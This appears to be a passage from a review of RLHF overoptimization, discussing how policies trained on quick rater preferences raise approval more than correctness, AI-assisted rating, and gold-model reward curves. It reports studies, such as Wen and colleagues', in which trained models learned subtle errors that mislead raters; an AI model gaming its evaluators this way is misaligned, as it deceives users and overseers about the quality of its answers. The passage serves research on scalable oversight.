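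Improving the training signal has more direct support. When Wen and colleagues rewarded policies for correct outputs, correctness rose, and approval of wrong outputs increased much less than under the original rewards. Raters evaluated 160 of the 250 questions in this test. In question answering, the explanations remained unconvincing because training had rewarded only the choice of answer. Many raters said they were unsure. Chandna's replication used an ordinary preference reward, and accuracy rose by 23 points once the policy and the reward model could read the passage. The judge there was a network, but giving it the passage is the same remedy as giving a human rater the source and time to read it.

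For harder tasks, researchers have proposed using language models to help raters. A model can write a critique of an answer, generate tests for a program or break a problem into smaller steps. Two models can also debate opposing answers in front of a judge. Wen and colleagues point out that most of this work, with the exception of one study of critiques, had not tested the methods on subtle errors that mislead people. An aid that helps raters catch ordinary mistakes may help less with the mistakes that remain after a policy has trained against the raters' judgment.

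### What "holds under human judgment" can mean

If the target is raters' quick preferences, the gold-model results hold when ratings collected in the same way as the training labels rise and fall where the gold score does. The human data from summarization and InstructGPT support the general shape of that curve. A gold model trained on quick choices may be a reasonable substitute for these raters because it has learned their habits, including their mistakes, so agreement between the model and the raters is weak evidence of quality. A gold model trained on Arena votes might have recorded a gain for Wen's policy, just as the raters did.

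The result would hold for careful judgment only if it appeared when the reward model was trained on quick labels and better-informed people judged the policy. If hurried raters overlook a fault that grows with optimization, careful ratings will peak earlier than quick ones, and a developer who relied on quick ratings would stop optimizing too late. Goel's study can't locate the peak in careful ratings because its experts rated only one trained policy.

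For checkable facts, researchers can draw the curve without a gold model or human raters by measuring accuracy at every checkpoint. Whether accuracy rises at all depends on the reward. Under Choi and colleagues' formula, a proxy with a correlation of 0.5 with quick approval, 0.3 with careful judgment and zero with correctness gives initial slopes of 0.71, 0.42 and zero, in standard deviations of each target per unit of d. A training run can therefore raise approval without raising accuracy. In Gao's experiment, any proxy that learns something from the gold model's labels will correlate with the gold score, so gold reward will rise at first. A proxy that learns from human preference labels may not correlate with the truth, so accuracy may not rise.
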